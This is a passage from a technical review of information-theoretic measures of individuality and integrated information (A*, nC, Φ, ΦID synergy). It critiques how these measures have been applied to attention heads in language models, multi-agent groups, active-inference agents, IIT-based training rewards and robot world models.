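| Every two-way cut | 5 × 10³⁰⁰ | Finds the weakest two-way cut for any measure |
| Queyranne's algorithm | 3 × 10⁸ | Finds the weakest cut if the measure is submodular |
| Spectral clustering | One per proposed cut | None that the cut is the weakest |
| Single parts | 1 | For total correlation and stochastic interaction, never below the weakest cut |

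Any cut we find has a value at least as high as the minimum, so finding a cut with a low value proves that integration is weak. If we find only cuts with high values, integration may still be weak, because the search may have missed a cut with a lower value.

### Why the largest candidate always wins

The search for individuals has a different problem, because choosing the candidate with the highest A* would always lead to the whole system, even if we could try every candidate. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that there are 2ᵈ − 2 ways to divide d parts into a candidate and an environment. This is twice the number of cuts, because either side can be the candidate.

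The proof uses the data-processing inequality, which states that processing a variable can't increase its information about anything else. Let B be a group of parts that we add to the candidate S. Discarding B is a form of processing, so

I(Sₜ;Sₜ₊₁) ≤ I(Sₜ,Bₜ;Sₜ₊₁) ≤ I(Sₜ,Bₜ;Sₜ₊₁,Bₜ₊₁).

The left side is A* before we add B and the right side is A* afterwards, so adding B never lowers A*. No candidate can therefore have a higher A* than the whole system. The whole system also has no environment, so nC, the flow from the environment, is zero, and the whole system counts as a perfect individual by both measures.

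In 2014, Krakauer and colleagues proposed expanding a candidate until adding more parts no longer improved its prediction of its own future. This rule excludes pure noise but includes every part that persists, even if it is unrelated to the rest. For example, two unrelated bits that never change have an A* of 1 bit each and 2 bits together. In the 2020 version, Krakauer and colleagues conclude that precise boundaries require a penalty for size, but they don't propose one.

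### Ways to stop the candidate growing

We can compare the remedies on a system of four independent fair bits, a, b, c and d. At every step, a and b swap values, and so do c and d. The obvious individuals are the pairs ab and cd.

| Candidate | A* | A* per part | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a and b | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| a, b and c | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| All four | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A size penalty doesn't isolate the pair. If we subtract λ bits per part, the pair scores 2 − 2λ and the whole system scores 4 − 4λ. The whole system scores higher if λ is below 1, and both scores are negative if λ is above 1. Dividing A* by the number of parts instead makes their scores equal.

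A normalised score can still be useful for finding a typical size. In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) simulated species that interact, reproduce and mutate, and calculated A* for 10,000 groups of each size. After they normalised by group size, groups of five or six species scored highest at mutation rates up to 3%. When every species affected every other equally, this advantage disappeared for groups larger than two. But averages over many groups don't identify the members of a particular individual, and Rajpal and colleagues say that comparing datasets will need better normalisation.

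Another option is to look for a local optimum, a candidate that gets worse whenever we add or remove one part. A* has no such peak below the whole system, because it never falls as the candidate grows. nC has local minima, which in the example include both pairs as well as the whole system, but a search that adds one part at a time can miss them. If three bits pass their values around a ring, nC is 1 bit for one of them, 1 bit for two, and 0 for all three. The search stops at the first bit because adding a second doesn't lower nC.

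We could instead require nC = 0 and keep the smallest candidates that also have a positive A*. This isolates the pairs in the example. In a densely connected layer, though, the whole layer may be the only exactly closed candidate, so we have to allow a small nonzero nC and choose an upper limit for it.

A result from the 2014 version helps to reject candidates cheaply. If the full state contains everything in the past that matters for the future, then

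nC ≥ I(Sₜ₊₁;Sₜ₋₁|Sₜ).

The right side measures how much the candidate's previous state improves a prediction of its next state from its current state. We can estimate it without recording the environment, and a positive value rules out closure. For the bit a, the next value always equals the previous one, so the bound is 1 bit, which is also the true nC.

Adding a test for integration deals with the whole system more directly. The weakest cut through all four bits runs between the pairs and loses nothing. The pair a and b has a whole-minus-sum of 2 bits, but adding c brings the minimum across cuts back to 0. IIT uses this approach to find the "complex", the group of parts with the highest integrated information. But every candidate needs its own search for the weakest cut, and with 20 parts there are about 1.7 billion ways to choose a candidate and cut it in two.

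We can also keep several nested candidates instead of choosing one, as Krakauer and colleagues want to do with organelles inside cells. *Info-Clustering* (2017) defines clusters as the largest groups whose shared information exceeds a threshold, and raising the threshold divides them into smaller groups. Because entropy is submodular, each threshold gives a unique finest partition. If we applied this method to a single moment, it would also group parts that merely receive the same noise. Doubrovinski also builds a nested structure, using the effects of overwriting each region, and adds an autonomy condition to mark preferred scales. To keep regions small, Doubrovinski accepts only those close to the minimum size that can reveal what the overwritten content was. In a network, a nested list would show how the candidates relate, but we would still need another reason to prefer one level.

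### Jumps in Φ

A small change in a system can change which cut is the weakest. If we report the same quantity that we minimise to choose the cut, the reported value still changes continuously, because the minimum of several continuous functions is continuous. But the reported value can jump if we choose the cut by its normalised value and report the unnormalised one.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied these jumps in networks of four and five binary units, which are small enough for Φ to be calculated exactly. It used the current version of IIT, which selects the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection and reports that cut's total loss.

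In one example, each of four units switches on if an odd number of the other three are on, and each follows this rule correctly 82.2% of the time. Severing one unit's three inputs loses 0.33 bits, while severing all twelve connections loses four times as much. The two cuts therefore tie on loss per connection, and the tie-breaking rule selects the one with the larger total loss, which an upper limit in the theory reduces to 1.13 bits. If one unit becomes even slightly less reliable, severing its inputs loses the least per connection, and Φ drops from 1.13 to 0.33 bits.

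Jumps don't require an exact tie like this one. He and colleagues varied the parameters of 400 random networks and found 849 jumps, 99% of which changed Φ by 25–100%. They also proved that in one region without ties or symmetry, every network has Φ either below 0.273 bits or above 0.870 bits. Any measure of integration that uses the normalisation by K could jump in the same way.

### What no amount of data can reveal

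Some measurements can't determine Φ at all. For example, a recurrent network with Φ = 0.28 bits and a feed-forward chain with Φ = 0 were built to respond to an input with exactly the same output probabilities two steps later, so no number of tests of that response can tell them apart. Internal recordings can, and recording one interior unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Every recurrent network provably has such a feed-forward twin for any chosen delay.

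Leaving out even one unit can be just as serious. In one case, four-unit networks with Φ as low as 0 and as high as 1.13 bits produced the same one-step recordings of three of their units when the fourth was unrecorded. Any valid 95% interval for Φ must then be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, however many recordings there are, and the largest possible Φ for four units is only 1.21 bits. Recording the missing unit or intervening on it would help.

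### The cost of certifying a claim

He and colleagues also worked out how many trials it takes to establish a claim such as "Φ is greater than c". A trial sets the network to some state and records what happens next. For each network that would make the claim false, we can calculate how much evidence an average trial provides against it. The information distance, D*, is the amount for the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, when we divide the trials among the possible experiments in the best way:

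D* = max over w of [ min over false alternatives of Σ wₐ KL(Pₐ‖P′ₐ) ].

Here wₐ is the share of trials that use experiment a, Pₐ gives the outcome probabilities in the real network, and P′ₐ gives those in the alternative. KL is the average log-likelihood ratio between them, in nats. If a method wrongly accepts a false claim with probability at most α, then the average number of trials it needs to establish a true one is at least

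ln(1/α)/D*.

With α = 5% and D* = 0.01 nats, that is about 300 trials. If D* is zero, as it is for the feed-forward twin, no method can reliably establish the claim.

The number of trials needed depends on how close the network is to a jump, even if its Φ is far above c. In one case, c was 0.5 bits and the true Φ was always about 0.39 bits higher. At a distance h from the jump, D* was 0.594h², so reducing h from 0.04 to 0.000625 raised the minimum from about 3,200 trials to 13 million. In simulations, the method tested needed 8 to 14 times the minimum.

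A lower bound on Φ can be much easier to establish than an exact value. Near the tie in the earlier example, networks with Φ = 1.13 and Φ = 0.33 bits produce almost identical data, so estimates sometimes missed by 0.80 bits. But Φ exceeds 0.31 bits on both sides of the jump, so confusing the two sides doesn't affect that bound. He and colleagues established the bound in every simulated dataset with 65,536 recorded steps.

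One cut with a small loss is enough to show that a system is weakly integrated, but showing that it is strongly integrated requires ruling out every such cut. He et al. found the same asymmetry when they looked for small sets of attention heads that determine a language model's answer. In a model with 336 heads, they needed 100 interventions to show that some set of three heads was enough for a factual recall task, and about 114,000 to show that no pair was. That model has only 56,280 pairs of heads, far fewer than the number of ways to cut a system of 20 parts.

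## What has been measured in trained networks

Researchers can calculate Φ exactly only for networks of a few binary units. Studies of full-size models simplify the problem, usually by treating large components as the units and reducing each to one number per time step. The most extensive example is *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026), which measured synergy and redundancy between attention heads in large language models.

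### Synergy between attention heads

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt and let it generate 100 tokens. They used 60 prompts, from correcting grammar to inventing a sport for Mars.
2. At each token, record the length (L2 norm) of every attention head's output vector.
3. For every pair of heads, use ΦID to split the information that the two lengths carry about their next values. Keep the piece that is synergistic at both steps and the piece that is redundant at both steps.
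4. Average each piece over all prompts and over all pairs that include a given head. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

They applied this to models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They also tested DeepSeek V2 Lite, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. For that model, they used the experts as the parts rather than the heads.

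In all of these models, the middle layers ranked as most synergistic and the early and late layers as most redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a synergistic core. They took the method from a study of the human brain that found a similar division between regions linked to complex thought and regions that handle senses and movement. As in the brain, the network of synergistic links had short paths between its nodes, while the network of redundant links divided into modules.

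To find out where the pattern comes from, they examined Pythia-1B, whose developers published its weights from many points in training. The pattern was missing at the earliest checkpoints and emerged gradually, so the transformer design alone doesn't produce it. An untrained network may still have synergy, because the ranks only compare heads within one model and don't show how much synergy the model has. Some heads would rank highest even if every synergy value were tiny.

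### Damaging and training the core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then tested whether the model depends on the synergistic heads. They switched off heads one after another and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model on the same text. Switching off the most synergistic heads first changed the predictions more than switching off heads in random order.

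They also added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Accuracy fell most when they added the noise to the most synergistic heads and least when they added it to the most redundant ones.

In the last experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave higher accuracy on MATH than training a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations over five runs each) or the redundant half (by about 5). With supervised learning from worked solutions, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three choices. They suggest that supervised learning encourages memorisation, which can happen anywhere in the network, while reinforcement learning encourages general skills. They may be right,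 but the reinforcement and supervised experiments also used different training data, which could have contributed to the difference in results.

 

These experiments don't separate synergy from depth, because most of the synergistic heads are in the middle layers, while the random heads came from all layers. A better comparison would use heads from the same layers that are less synergistic, but the paper doesn't report one. Other researchers disagree about how much the middle layers matter, and some have removed several of them with little loss of performance. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that the tests in those studies may not have required much integration.

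### What the length of a vector leaves out

Using lengths avoids one problem with coordinates, because rotating the space inside a head doesn't change the length of its output. But other changes do affect length while leaving the network's behaviour the same. For example, we can double the first coordinate of a head's output and halve the weights that multiply it. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5 before this change, and their lengths are about 7.2 and 10 after it. The model's synergy scores can therefore change even though it computes the same outputs.

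Measuring only the length of a head's output also discards its direction. If a head switches between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the next layer may receive a clear signal, but the recorded length stays constant and so carries no information. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that length is a simplification. They also left out the feed-forward layers, which hold a large share of a transformer's weights.

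Measuring pairs can't reveal larger wholes either. Suppose three heads each carry a random bit, and the only thing that persists is whether the sum is odd or even. Together the three heads carry 1 bit of information about their future, but no pair carries any. A high average over pairs also doesn't show that the top-ranked heads form a group, because each head's average includes its pairs with heads outside the core.

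### Synergy without interaction

A more serious problem comes from the definition of redundancy. *Considering dynamical synergy and integrated information* (Varley, 2024) describes two independent bits that both flip at every step. Together they carry 2 bits of information about their next state, and each carries 1. Under minimum-mutual-information redundancy, synergy is the whole's information minus that of the more informative part, which gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit even though the bits never interact. The whole-minus-sum measure correctly gives 0.

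The score for attention heads makes the problem worse because it counts only information that is synergistic at both steps. Solving the ΦID equations for these two bits gives 2 bits of persistent synergy, offset by negative terms elsewhere in the decomposition. All values in the table are in bits.

| System | Whole-minus-sum | Persistent synergy | Persistent redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent bits that both flip at every step | 0 | 2 | 0 |
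| Two random bits whose sum stays odd or stays even | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One unchanging bit, copied in both parts | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Two unrelated bits therefore score higher than the pair with real synergy. When two parts are independent, each has some amount of information about its own next value, and persistent synergy is twice the smaller of these two amounts. If the lengths of two unrelated heads were Gaussian, each with a correlation of 0.5 between successive tokens, the pair would score 0.42 bits.

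It isn't entirely clear which definition the study of attention heads used. Its methods section gives the original 2010 definition, but Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that the study used minimum mutual information. Rosas co-wrote both papers. For the three systems above, the two definitions give the same values if independent parts have no doubly redundant information.

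The synergistic core could therefore consist partly of heads that change slowly and independently of one another. This would also fit the other results. Heads might start out alike and specialise during training, and removing a specialised head would do more damage than removing one of several similar heads. Pairing each head's lengths with another head's lengths from a different response would test this, because it keeps the persistence of each head but removes any interaction. The paper describes no such control.

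A study of essays shows how easily the same definition, minimum mutual information, can mislead. In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) used language models to estimate how much two premises help to predict the claim they support. Across 325 claims, synergy averaged 0.32 bits per token under this definition, which gives values at the top of the range that Van Santen and colleagues derived. Goodall and colleagues took this to mean that the premises provided more information together than the sum of what they provided separately. But whole-minus-sum, which measures that difference directly, averaged −0.34 bits per token for the same claims, so on average the premises provided less information together than that sum.

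Short recordings add to the uncertainty. A response of 100 tokens contains 99 transitions. If the lengths of two unrelated heads each have a correlation of 0.9 between steps, those transitions carry only about as much information as ten independent samples, and the lengths will typically correlate at about 0.3 by chance. Averaging over 60 prompts reduces the random error but not the bias. The bias is larger for heads that change slowly, so it can affect how the heads rank.

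### Groups of agents and their controls

Riedl and Rosas describe a better-controlled experiment on groups of language models. Riedl asked groups of ten agents to propose whole numbers that added up to a hidden target. The agents didn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl treated the agents as the parts and the group's error as a feature of the whole. The practical test for emergence was positive, meaning that the group's error provided more information about its own future than the sum of what the individual agents provided.

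A positive result alone doesn't show that the agents interact. In *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025) studied random walkers, points that move a random distance at each step, and treated their average position as the feature of the whole. Their formulas give a positive score even when the walkers never affect one another. For ten such walkers between steps 10 and 11, the average position carries 1.20 nats of information about its next value, and each walker's position carries 0.048 nats about that same value. The test subtracts the total for the ten walkers from the figure for the average, giving 1.20 − 0.48 = 0.72 nats. Liardi and colleagues suggest calling such a feature "statistically autonomous" instead of emergent.

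The error of Riedl's groups is also a sum over the parts, so the same thing could happen there. Riedl therefore compared the results with a baseline that accounts for the persistence of each series and tried a second definition of redundancy, and the findings held up. Riedl also assigned instructions at random, and only groups whose agents were told to think about what the others might do settled into stable collective behaviour.

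### Small networks trained on tasks

Earlier work measured synergy in networks small enough to treat each neuron as a part. Riedl and Rosas report that Proca and colleagues found in 2024 that synergy increased as networks learned more varied tasks, and that tasks that required combining several inputs depended on synergistic neurons. Other researchers evolved reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks with mostly fixed connections, and found that the networks' dynamics became more synergistic.

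*Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) studies recurrent networks that store and recall patterns, with redundancy rather than synergy as the learning goal. It treats each neuron as a channel that receives information about the other neurons and outputs one of two values, and it divides the entropy of that output into five components. The information is finite because the output has only two possible values. The decomposition describes what a single neuron's output contains, but doesn't test whether a group of neurons persists as a whole.

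### Φ in agents with a tiny internal model

Some of the most direct measurements come from active inference, a framework in which an agent learns a model of its surroundings and chooses actions it expects to lead to preferred observations. The agent tries to minimise free energy, which is high when its observations are surprising. In *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024) simulated agents that move around a racetrack, using two binary sensors to avoid the walls. Each agent's internal model had two, three or four binary nodes.

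They calculated three measures from recent versions of IIT and one of their own, Φ_T:

Φ_T = Σ I(Xᵢ,ₜ₊₁; other nodesₜ | Xᵢ,ₜ, actionₜ).

Each term measures how much the other nodes improve a prediction of node i beyond what the node's own state and the action provide. This is nC for a single-node candidate, conditioned on the action. Φ_T is the sum of these nC values over all nodes, so a high value means that the individual nodes are far from closed.

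Across 1,000 agents of each size, lower free energy was associated with higher Φ_T, most strongly with four nodes. The total correlation of the agent's model had a similar relationship with free energy. The IIT measures were more weakly related to it, and their values were on very different scales.

An agent's free energy had almost no correlation with its success at avoiding walls (between −0.11 and 0.01). A few agents predicted their observations very well while spending nearly all their time stuck against a wall. Langer and colleagues also had to supply part of the model by sampling instead of letting the agents learn it. Agents that learned everything at once usually ended up repeating a single turn, and their internal states were no longer related to what they observed.

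### A reward based on IIT

In *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026) used a quantity from IIT to train a seven-billion-parameter language model. They reduced the vector for each generated token to four or five principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. They recorded only whether each component was above or below the mean, which gives 16 or 32 possible states. They then counted how often each state followed another to get a table of transition probabilities.

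For each token, they calculated its intrinsic information. On the effect side, this is

p(next state | current state) × log [ p(next state | current state) / p(next state) ],

for the next state that gives the largest value, where p(next state) is an average over all possible current states. A matching quantity looks back at the previous state, and the reward combines the two. It is high when each state reliably leads to one particular state and reliably follows from one.

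The quantity doesn't measure integration, meaning whether the units work together, because it is computed without cutting the system in two. For example, five unrelated units that kept their states forever would score log₂ 32 = 5 bits on the effect side, the maximum for five units. Akbari and colleagues also tried a reward based on Φ, but they could compute it only for three units, and it brought no clear benefit. They state that a high value wouldn't mean the model is conscious.

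The transition table is also a poor description of the network. A transformer uses all earlier tokens, so the next state depends on much more than the current one. The table's probabilities come from observed sequences, but IIT requires setting the system to each state and seeing what follows.

Training with this reward and a reward for correct answers cut the average response length by up to 27% on MATH problems and 31% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy on MATH stayed at 89%. On GPQA it rose from 17% to 23%, but a model trained only for correct answers reached 40%. A reward for confident predictions didn't shorten the responses, so confidence alone doesn't explain the effect.

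Akbari and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to stronger cause and effect within the text, but estimation error might also contribute. With 32 states there are 1,024 possible transitions, and a state that occurs only once appears to determine its successor with certainty. Such states are more common in short responses, which could make them look more deterministic than they are. A comparison with an ordinary length penalty would show whether the IIT-inspired quantity adds anything.

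### The latent states of world models

Researchers have estimated mutual information in large world models, but for other purposes. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) asked whether a robot's world model contains the information the robot needs to avoid accidents. In one task, a robot arm had to lift a pan of wax from a hotplate before the wax exceeded 72°C. In another, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice.

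A linear probe was trained to predict a safety label, such as "too hot", from the world model's encoding of the current observation. The entropy of the label minus the probe's average log loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the encoding and the label. The score is this bound divided by the label's entropy, so a value of 1 means the encoding determines the label completely.

For the wax, ordinary camera images scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80. The probe on camera images was right 87% of the time because most moments were safe, but its accuracy was only 63% when safe and unsafe moments were given equal weight. A safety controller that used only camera images let the wax overheat in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used infrared always lifted the pan in time. The wax scores come from only about four of the 40 recordings, which were left for the final evaluation.

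For the rice, camera images scored 0.96, because spilled rice is visible. Yet for more than half of the actions that caused a spill, the world model that used only these images put the probability of a spill below 20%. It could not detect beforehand whether the bottle was full. A high score for the current state is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict what happens next. The probe also used only the encoding of the current observation, so it missed anything the model kept in memory.

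*Simplifying Latent Dynamics with Softly State-Invariant World Models* (2024) penalises the mutual information between the latent state and the change an action makes to that state during training. This penalty doesn't measure individuality either, because it can be zero even when an object's position perfectly predicts its next position, as when an action moves the object one step to the right wherever it is.

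As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have computed A*, A, nC, NTIC or local integration on the latent state of a large learned world model. The closest work computed Φ_T on internal models of two to four binary nodes. *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* applied an integration measure to two latent variables of trained agents, and Mai and colleagues measured how long single sparse autoencoder features stay active. Neither study tested a group of variables against the rest of the model.

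The studies also made very different choices about what to measure:

| Study | Parts | Why the information is finite | Source of the estimate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Heads or experts, one length each | Two lengths don't determine the next two | Series of 100 tokens | All pairs |
| Langer and colleagues | Two to four internal nodes | Binary nodes | Learned probability tables | Single nodes for Φ_T, weakest cuts for IIT |
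| Akbari and colleagues | Three to five principal components | Binary components | Counts of token transitions | None for intrinsic information |
| Kim and colleagues | The whole encoding | Binary safety label | Log loss of a linear probe | None |

None of the results for large models identifies an individual. The synergistic core is a set of high-ranking heads, and nobody has measured how well its current state predicts its next one or how much information enters it from outside. Its nC would probably be high, because the middle layers receive input from the early layers at every token. The measurements on world models show what information about the world an encoding contains, but not whether any part of the latent state carries its own information forward.

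The probe that Kim and colleagues used could help answer this, because the same subtraction gives a lower bound on A* if the target is a candidate's next state instead of a safety label.
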